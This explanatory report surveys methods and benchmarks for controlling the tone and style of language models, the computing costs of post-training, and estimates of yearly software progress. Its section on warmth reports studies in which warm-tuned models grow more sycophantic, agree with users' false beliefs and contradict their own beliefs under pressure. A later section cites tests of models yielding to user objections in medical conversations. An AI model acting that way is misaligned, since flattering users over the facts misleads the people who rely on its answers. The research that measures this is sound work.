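The program may contain a prompt, training examples or added parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a computer can check, such as length limits, the pretrained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters needed a program of about 2.5×10⁷ bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (roughly 1 kilobyte) made little further difference.

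This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the models' post-training had included data for the same test, which may explain part of the effect.

### K-Steering: several tones at once

The shop might want its refund emails to be both empathetic and concise. With ordinary activation steering, it would average the vectors for the two tones, which weakens both, and the two may interfere with each other. Oozeer and colleagues designed K-Steering to avoid these problems.

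They train a small neural network, a classifier, to recognise all the tones from the model's activations. While the main model writes, the program calculates which change to the activations would most increase the classifier's scores for the requested tones, and makes that change:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

Here a is the current activations, and L is the average score of the unwanted tones minus the average score of the wanted ones. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it from a lowers L. The program calculates this direction from the current activations, so the direction can differ from one email to the next, whereas a CAA vector is fixed.

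To test K-Steering, the researchers built ToneBank, a set of 1,184 questions that a model can answer in any of six tones, including expert, casual, cautious and empathetic. They tried K-Steering on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and compared it with CAA and another vector method, deep causal transcoding. For each method, they looked for the greatest steering strength that still left the text coherent. They then used a separate classifier to measure how much steering had raised the probability of the requested tones.

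On Olmo 2, K-Steering raised that probability by 0.37 for single tones, compared with 0.11 for CAA and 0.18 for deep causal transcoding. For combinations of three tones, the gains shrank to 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. K-Steering led in most other ToneBank comparisons, but on Mistral-7B with two tones, CAA gained 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09.

These scores come from the model's activations rather than the text that readers see. When GPT-4o-mini judged the text, it picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of 15 comparisons, even though the researchers had chosen cases where the classifier's scores differed most. With three tones from ToneBank, it picked CAA on two of the three models. K-Steering is clearly stronger for single tones, but there is only weak evidence that it solves the problem of combining them.

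### System prompt strength: a dial for instructions

Dong and colleagues added an adjustable strength to ordinary instructions. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for every token. One run uses the shop's system prompt and the other a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." The program then combines the two sets of logits:

z = z_shop + α(z_shop − z_default)

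Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prompting. Higher values of α favour words that the shop's prompt makes more likely than the default does. In terms of probabilities, each word's new weight is p_shop^(1+α) / p_default^α, and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that under the warm prompt, the email has a 30% chance of beginning with "Thank" and a 10% chance of beginning with "Your". Under the default prompt these probabilities are reversed, and every other word has the same probability under both prompts. With α = 1, the weight of "Thank" becomes 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9 and that of "Your" becomes 0.1² / 0.3 ≈ 0.033, while the other words keep a combined weight of 0.6. After rescaling, "Thank" has a probability of 59% and "Your" 2%.

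The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five kinds of task. On IFEval, setting α to 1 raised strict accuracy on every model, by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The gains average 3.1 points, less than the 5.2 the researchers report in their text. In a test more closely related to tone, models had to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 or 25. Qwen-2.5-14B missed the target reading level by an average of 3.4 school grades without the dial and 1.8 with α = 2.

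IFEval scores fell on every model when the strength, α, rose from 1 to 2, and strong settings could also reduce accuracy on unrelated work. The best α was higher for instructions that went against the model's usual helpfulness, such as refusing questions outside its assigned subject.

### The cost of each method

The following estimates are for using the methods on a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. They assume 450 tokens per email, 300 per sample text and fifteen passes through a training set the size of LIMA's. The K-Steering estimate covers reading six answers to each ToneBank question.

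| Method | Computing done once (FLOP) | Extra computing per email |
|---|---|---|
| 50-token instruction | None | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 5×10¹⁷ | None |
| Activation steering with 100 pairs | 8×10¹⁴ | Under 0.001% |
| K-Steering, one step at one layer | 3×10¹⁶ | About 0.03% |
| System prompt strength | None | About 100% |

Which method needs the least computing depends on how many emails the shop sends. Dong and colleagues call the burden of their second run negligible compared with fine-tuning and maintaining a separate model for each use. That is true for occasional use, but training on a token takes only about three times as much computing as running the model on one. The second run would therefore use more computing than the fine-tuning after about 34 million tokens, or 110,000 replies of 300 tokens each. A busy chatbot could send that many replies in a day.

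Real post-training pipelines need more computing than these minimal versions because developers also use them to teach reasoning, coding and safety. Records for newer models still show that the final tuning runs use a small fraction of the computing used for pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for Olmo 3, including an Instruct version for ordinary chat and a Think version that reasons at length before it answers.

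| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.783 million GPU hours | 5,000 GPU hours | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32 billion parameters | 1.121 million GPU hours | 7,128 GPU hours | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 1.121 million GPU hours | 96,561 GPU hours | 8.6% |

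The pretraining figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 include training on longer texts, and Olmo 3's also includes an early round of reasoning examples shared by its Think and Instruct versions. The Think version takes far more computing to tune because it has to write long solutions during reinforcement learning, averaging over 10,000 tokens. That extra computing goes toward reasoning ability, so the Instruct version better indicates how much computing it takes to shape a chatbot's tone.

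Computing figures for final runs exclude failed attempts and experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that these made up 68.5% of the computing for Olmo 3's pretraining, but more than 91% for every stage of post-training, including 97.1% for DPO. If these shares apply to the Instruct version, counting failed attempts and experiments raises its post-training computing from 0.6% of pretraining computing to between 2% and 7%.

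Producing artificial training examples and filtering prompts for post-training took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip. This work caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs together. The researchers do not report how much of the work was for controlling style.

Post-training also takes more time than its share of the computing suggests. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), states that it took about 9 of the 56 days needed for the larger Think model, partly because they repeated each stage with different settings and lost time to unstable machines.

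### The abilities that pretraining pays for

A company that already has a capable model needs almost no extra hardware to control its tone. A new tone can take as little as a one-sentence instruction or a hundred pairs of emails. But these methods work only because the model can already phrase the same thing in many ways.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this by applying the same adaptation methods to an Olmo 3 network with random parameters, before any pretraining. Its best score on IFEval was 26.6%, and some of that came from rules that are easy to satisfy by accident. After pretraining, the best score was 68.5%.

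Network size made a large difference to how well older models made careful edits. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how well models could follow feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence, a precise edit much like making an email warmer without changing its facts. The InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the one with 175 billion succeeded 35.6% of the time. The untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters managed 38.5%, so tuning had not improved this ability. Raters had preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that same GPT-3, which suggests that people can prefer a small model's responses to a large one's even when the small model is much worse at careful rewriting.

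Size also matters in newer models, but differences in training can matter as much. In Dong and colleagues' tests of how far a single persona statement shifted a model's answers, Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.60, 0.69 and 0.76. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 0.76, with a quarter as many parameters as the largest Qwen model.

Pretraining a small network can also take a lot of computing. Morrison and colleagues measured 246,513 GPU hours for the Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion parameters. If its Nvidia H100 chips ran at a third of their peak speed, as in the estimate for GPT-4, the total was about 3×10²³ FLOP. That is nearly as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. Developers can put a similar amount of computing into a smaller network by training it on more text, and the smaller network then needs less computing to run.

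Pretraining also supports coding, translation and everything else a model does, so counting all of its computing toward tone control would be as misleading as counting none. If style improves while the base model stays the same, the improvement is almost entirely software progress. When a company releases a new base model and better style control together, the improvement could come from the base model or the tuning method. Separating the two would require applying the old and new tuning methods to the same base model.

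## Tests of how well models control tone and style

To measure how well models control tone, researchers ask them for a particular tone many times and score the replies. The scores come from human readers, fixed formulas or another language model, and these don't always agree. The tests provide information missing from release dates, which show when a control reached users, and from training records, which show how much computing it took.

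### From a general tone to an exact word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether control weakens as requests become more specific. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features such as repetition), each at three levels. A level 1 target is a general quality, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 adds a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and level 3 requires a particular word, such as "hooray". Each level has eight targets per domain and 30 test questions per target, for 2,160 questions in all.

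The researchers used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They tested prompts with and without examples, and three kinds of activation steering, each with a different way of choosing the direction to add. PCA takes the main direction in which the activations vary, DiffMean uses a difference of averages, much as CAA does, and RePS learns a direction by training on pairs of answers.

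GPT-4.1 mini rated every reply from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/target + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 scores only 2, although its ordinary average is 3, so a strong tone can't make up for incoherent text. These are the average scores across the three models and three domains:

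| Method | Level 1: general quality | Level 2: way of expressing it | Level 3: exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA steering | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean steering | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS steering | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become more specific. In their data, this is true only of activation steering, and nearly all the loss comes at level 3. Prompting worked about equally well at every level. The likely reason is that a prompt can name the word "hooray", while a steering vector makes a range of excited wording more probable.

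SteerEval also defines "specific" in terms of wording. It does not test whether a model can make a reply slightly or much warmer, which is what someone adjusting ChatGPT's warmth setting wants.

### What human readers notice

Activation steering has an adjustable strength, and *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can perceive it. The researchers built a vector for each of six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments and added it to every layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 19 prompts at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35.

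The researchers collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Each person read the texts for one prompt and rated all six emotions, as well as how easy the text was to understand, on scales from 0 to 7. The average ratings for the target emotion were:

| Target emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
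| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions grew stronger as the strength setting increased, though joy peaked at 4.63 at a setting of 0.30 and then fell. Clarity stayed steady up to a setting of about 0.15 and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The usable settings therefore cover less than half of the range tested.

Steering also changed emotions other than the target. Human raters found texts steered towards anger more disgusted and sad, and texts steered towards fear sadder. An automatic emotion classifier did not detect these changes, and its scores for the other emotions stayed stable or fell. For the target emotion, the classifier's average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.78 on average, but at only 0.16 for surprise. Automatic scores can therefore detect the intended tone but miss other changes in the text.

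Individual readers often disagreed about the same text. For the five emotions that responded to steering, a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging ten people's ratings raised the reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87. Steering that works for the average reader may still feel wrong to a particular user.

### The amount of change and its side effects

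Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both the amount of change and the side effects. They use simple formulas to score a text from 0 to 1 on each of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on sentence length and the number of syllables per word.

Let z₀ be the position of the original text in this space, z* the position the user wants and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The researchers define three measures, all of which are 0 for a perfect rewrite:

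steering error = distance from ẑ to z*

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z₀ to z*

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance from z₀ to ẑ

Miscalibration shows whether the text moved too little or too far in the direction the user wanted. Orthogonality is the share of the movement that went in directions the user didn't ask for.

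Suppose a shop wants a more formal refund email that is no harder to read. The original scores 0.2 for formality and 0.3 for difficulty, and the target is (0.6, 0.3). The model's version scores (0.5, 0.7). Formality is 0.1 short of the target and difficulty is 0.4 too high, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, since the model made three quarters of the requested change. The text moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

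Returning the original email unchanged would give a steering error of 0.40, slightly better than the rewrite's, which is why the other two measures are needed. The unchanged email would have no side effects, but its miscalibration would be 1 because it makes none of the requested change.

In the main test, models rewrote 64 texts from news, social media, novels and screen synopses, each towards 32 different targets. The prompts asked for changes in three of the four attributes, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Moving texts at random gave a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. The lowest median orthogonality for any model was 0.718, so side effects were a large part of even the best model's changes.

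The larger version of Llama 3.1 came closer to making the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. Unrequested changes to other attributes hardly decreased, partly because models link some attributes. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 also tended to make it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

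Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. More detailed prompts improved the amount of change but left severe side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. But each further doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

The third remedy was reinforcement learning, with the steering error as the penalty. On a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it cut the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Choosing the best of 128 attempts by the model without this training gave an error of 0.210, so training reduced the error more than using 128 times as much computing at the time of use. However, the comparison favours training, because the training used the same formulas as the test.

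The formulas also only roughly match what readers perceive. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model added phrases such as "totally getting roasted". Most people would find the new version easier to read, but its reading level by the formula rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because its average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The researchers chose formulas because anyone can check them, and left broader qualities of style to later work.

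### How fast the scores have risen

The longest-running tests measure how well models follow precise instructions rather than how well they control tone. The best known, IFEval, uses 25 types of instruction that a computer can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 IFEval no longer separated strong models from weak ones, since even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

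High IFEval scores came partly from training for the test. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for a test called IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on it. Anyone who measured progress by IFEval alone would have mistaken familiarity with its 25 types of instruction for a general ability to follow instructions.

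The same researchers' training experiment provides a cleaner rate. They started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released in November 2024, and replaced its last training stage. The new stage used reinforcement learning on prompts with several checkable instructions each, and a program rewarded the model for every instruction it followed. They published the results in July 2025, eight months after the original release:

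| Test | Original Tülu 3 | Retrained version | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.4% | 92.2% | +15 points |
| IFBench | 28.9% | 44.6% | +24 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality of replies) | 34.5% | 21.3% | −20 points |

Both versions are the same size and had the same pretraining, so better chips or a larger pretraining budget can't explain the difference. A typical run took about a day on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU hours. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took more than 1,000 times as many GPU hours.

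These yearly rates are not forecasts, because a first attempt at a neglected skill often brings a large gain and scores cannot exceed 100%. At 24 points a year, the model would reach that limit on IFBench in less than two and a half years. Gains in percentage points also understate progress near the top of the scale. The IFEval gain was smaller in points, but the failure rate fell by more than half, compared with about a fifth on IFBench.

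The fall in the AlpacaEval score suggests the model had become too literal. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward for the overall quality of the reply.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis still lists IFBench in *All evaluations*, but researchers now also use harder tests. *LIFT* (2026) describes several of them. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, ComplexConstraints has up to 40 criteria per prompt, and MOSAIC combines up to 20 rules about format, style or structure. *LIFT* adds rules that apply to only part of a reply. Researchers need new tests once models master the old ones, but scores on different tests can't form a single trend line.

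No test has measured tone itself with the same method over several years. SteerEval compared models from a single year. Diallo and colleagues report that steering was more consistent on Llama 3 than on Alpaca, a 2023 model they used in earlier work, but they did not run the same human evaluation on Alpaca.

The closest substitute is a steerability test that Chang and colleagues ran on GPT models dated from January 2024 to April 2025 and on Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Newer models made smaller errors in how much they changed the text, but overall steering error barely improved and side effects remained severe. All of these models are now more than a year and a half old, so the results don't show how well GPT-6 or current versions of Claude perform.

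Nobody can say whether tone control has improved faster or slower than hardware without a longer record of test scores. Even with one, researchers would have to convert point gains into compute-equivalent gains before comparing them with chip performance per dollar.

### Warmth and factual errors

A model can also adopt the requested tone but become less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer but keep their exact meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They compared the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

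The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average for ordinary questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

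To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. Standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed most of the problem. The warm models did about as well on them as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

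In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the conversations used for training were so different from the test questions that any fine-tuning on them might make a model less accurate. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on versions of 15,870 similar conversations. One version kept the original replies, and the others had replies rewritten to be warm or to suit the subject. They also built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions.

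The table gives the average change in percentage points across the three models. The factual accuracy score combines three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, and the honesty score measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Training examples | Tone of the replies | Factual accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations | Original | −6.3 | −3 |
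| General conversations | Warm | −5.9 | +5 |
| General conversations | Suited to the subject | −5.8 | +20 |
| Similar to the test questions | Warm | −0.6 | −15 |
| Similar to the test questions | Suited to the subject | −1.9 | +2 |

The first two rows support the objection, because training on the original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. The loss almost disappeared with better-matched examples. But warm training on those examples lowered honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, while training on a tone suited to the subject did not lower it on average. The honesty test has only 125 questions and its results varied widely between models, so the averages are imprecise.

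Prompting a model to be warm can change its accuracy without retraining, so training data can't explain the effect. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. It scored highest on that test when told to be warm only about emotional content. Given the instruction to be warm in every reply, Llama 3.1 scored much higher in mathematics and much lower in medical reasoning.

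Warmth therefore seems able to reduce accuracy in some models, but part of the loss in the fine-tuned models may come from the training conversations. Shi and colleagues did not retrain larger models, and Ibrahim and colleagues' control used cold replies rather than the original replies. Retraining the larger models on the original replies would show how much of the loss is due to warmth.

Warmth is also hard to score. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual answers from 1 to 5, used the median ratings to pick the more empathetic answer in each pair, and checked how often automatic judges picked the same one. GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time. A warmth formula from the earlier research that Ibrahim and colleagues relied on agreed only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. But empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and human raters had separately confirmed that Ibrahim and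 colleagues' warm models sounded warmer.

### Drift over long conversations

A model may adopt a tone in its first reply and gradually return to its usual voice, which researchers call drift. The tests of tone by Xu, Diallo, Chang and their colleagues would not detect this because they all score single replies. IFBench includes some exchanges with an earlier request and reply, but these are short.

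A model can score well on single replies and still often fail over a whole conversation. If it keeps to a style in 98% of its replies and each slip is independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 replies without a slip (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Slips may not be independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one slip could make the next more likely.

An instruction also becomes a smaller part of the text as a conversation grows. After 20 exchanges of 450 tokens, a 50-token instruction makes up about 0.6% of the text. Its influence may be larger than that share, since models can give instructions more weight than other text. Activation steering avoids this dilution because the program adds the same vector for every new token, but its effect on long conversations also needs testing.

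The available evidence on longer conversations concerns opinions more than tone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on models' habits of speech, describes work by Kim and colleagues, who tested ten models in medical conversations in which the user objected more and more strongly. The models' resistance depended on the medical task and on how they responded to the objections. The models also ranked differently on this test than on SycEval, another test of sycophancy, so a good result on one such test may not carry over to another.

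### The sameness of model prose

Drift is easy to notice partly because chatbots have a recognisable default voice. In the human evaluation of style vectors, the unsteered model's texts were mildly cheerful whatever the prompt, averaging 2.57 out of 7 for joy and no more than 1.47 for any other emotion. In the rewriting test, Llama 3.3 shifted easy, informal texts towards harder and more formal language even when the request mentioned only difficulty.

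However, models don't all sound alike. Milička and colleagues, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, compared 16 models in English and Czech. They found that grammatical register, the mix of constructions typical of a kind of writing, varied with the model, the prompt and the language. A prompt can therefore move a model away from its usual register, at least for a while.

Scoring replies one at a time doesn't reveal repetition across them. A refund email that opens with "Thank you for your patience" may get full marks for warmth, and so may the next thousand emails that open the same way. To measure repetition, a test has to compare many replies with one another and with the range of openings that human writers would use for the same task.

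## Statistical estimates of software progress

Unlike tone control, general capability has a long record of test scores. Researchers have collected the scores of nearly 200 language models on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, and estimated how much training compute many of them used. If a newer model scores higher than an older one trained with the same compute, better software is the likely reason. To turn such comparisons into a yearly rate, researchers need a common scale for the scores and a way to subtract the effect of larger training runs.

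### One scale for many tests

A single test, or benchmark, soon stops distinguishing between strong models, as happened with IFEval, and a very hard one can't distinguish between weak models, because they all score close to 0%. Ho and colleagues therefore linked many benchmarks of different difficulty to compare models over several years. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

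The ECI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the examples of WeirdML, a coding test with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

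A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models took some tests from each set. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. Estimated capability rises steadily with release date and training compute. The calculation does not assume this rise, because it uses neither as an input.

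The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test because the index measures a broad ability and can underrate a specialised model. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks AI agents could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

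### From capability to a yearly gain

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their scale has different units from the ECI, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They described each model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the software. The compute needed for a given capability is then F = e^((C − b)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, that compute falls by a factor of

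yearly gain = e^(Δb / k)

This is the compute-equivalent gain from one year of software progress.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in software. Meta's original LLaMA family has four models of different sizes, all trained with the same recipe. These gave k = 0.18, so ten times as much compute adds 0.18 × ln 10 = 0.41 units of capability. Subtracting the effect of compute from the capability of each leading model leaves b, which rose by 0.30 a year. A year of software progress therefore adds as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.18) = e^1.67, or about 5.

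The 95% interval for the change in b runs from 0.12 to 0.48, which gives yearly gains of about 2 to 14. The paper rounds these to one significant digit and reports 2 to 10. This interval covers only the trend in b and leaves out the additional uncertainty about k.

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues averaged k over three generations of Llama models. With k = 0.168 and b changing by 0.297 a year, the gain is about sixfold per year.

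The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so software accounted for slightly more than half of the growth and larger training runs for the rest. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli estimated a similar software share of 55%, based on yearly growth of 6.3x in software and 4.5x in compute.

### Different methods, different answers

The estimate is fragile because k is in the exponent. If compute has a smaller effect on capability, software has to explain more of the growth. Ho and colleagues tried several approaches, with very different results:

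| Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |
| Average k from all three families | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models at once | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of similar models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |

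The researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low k (0.12), and they trust that result less. Using all models at once provides more data but probably underestimates software progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression, so some of the software gains are attributed to compute.

Software progress can also be estimated without the formula, by comparing models directly. The researchers grouped models of similar capability and measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each group fell. Each group has so few models that chance can have a huge effect on the estimate. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of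 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

### The earlier estimate of 3 times a year

Before this work, the most widely cited estimate was about 3 times a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on language models released between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes the gains from teaching models to follow instructions and reason. With updated data, its 95% interval is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

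Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, describes a serious weakness in the older one. That paper's model assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

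A simpler comparison still implies a 2- to 5-fold gain in software efficiency each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho derived this range by using other GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score.

Ho's own best guess, published in February 2026, is that software improves about 10-fold a year when all post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho says this judgement could change from day to day. One reason for a figure above the older estimate is that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

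### Catching up with an existing model

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind. The developer knows the goal is reachable, may know which methods worked, and can train on text generated by the stronger model. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

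Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't by itself produce a model more capable than any before. Researchers therefore distinguish catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, from frontier progress, which is the contribution of better software to the most capable models. Catch-up progress matters more for how quickly an ability spreads to smaller companies or to people who might misuse it, while frontier progress matters more for how far AI could advance if the supply of compute stopped growing.

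The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Scher set a series of thresholds on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold, Scher fitted a line through the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The median gain was 16 times a year. An average weighted toward the better-documented thresholds was 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

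Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a reduction of about 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons at length and writes many more tokens, so running it through the tests costs more. The extra computing each time someone uses the model offsets some of the saving in training.

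One critic objected that a few inefficient models had produced the high rates. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would seem much more efficient by comparison. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold as Grok 3 with far less compute about a week later, which is too short a time for software to have improved that much.

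When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because the rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests.

Scher and the critic disagreed less than one would expect from the headline. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one high threshold would fall by a factor of 20 over the next year, and the critic predicted a factor of about 13.

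Distillation explains little of the gap between these rates and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6. They had excluded the distilled models they could identify, and including them lowered the estimate only to 5. Their direct comparison, which resembles Scher's method, gave 10. The choice of method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier.

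### Faster progress since 2024

These rates are averages, and progress may have sped up during the period they cover. Of the 149 models Epoch AI looked at from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 set a new ECI record. A line with one bend fitted those 17 better than a straight line. The best-fitting date for the bend was April 8, 2024, when growth rose by 85%, from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could fall between March 2023 and August 2024.

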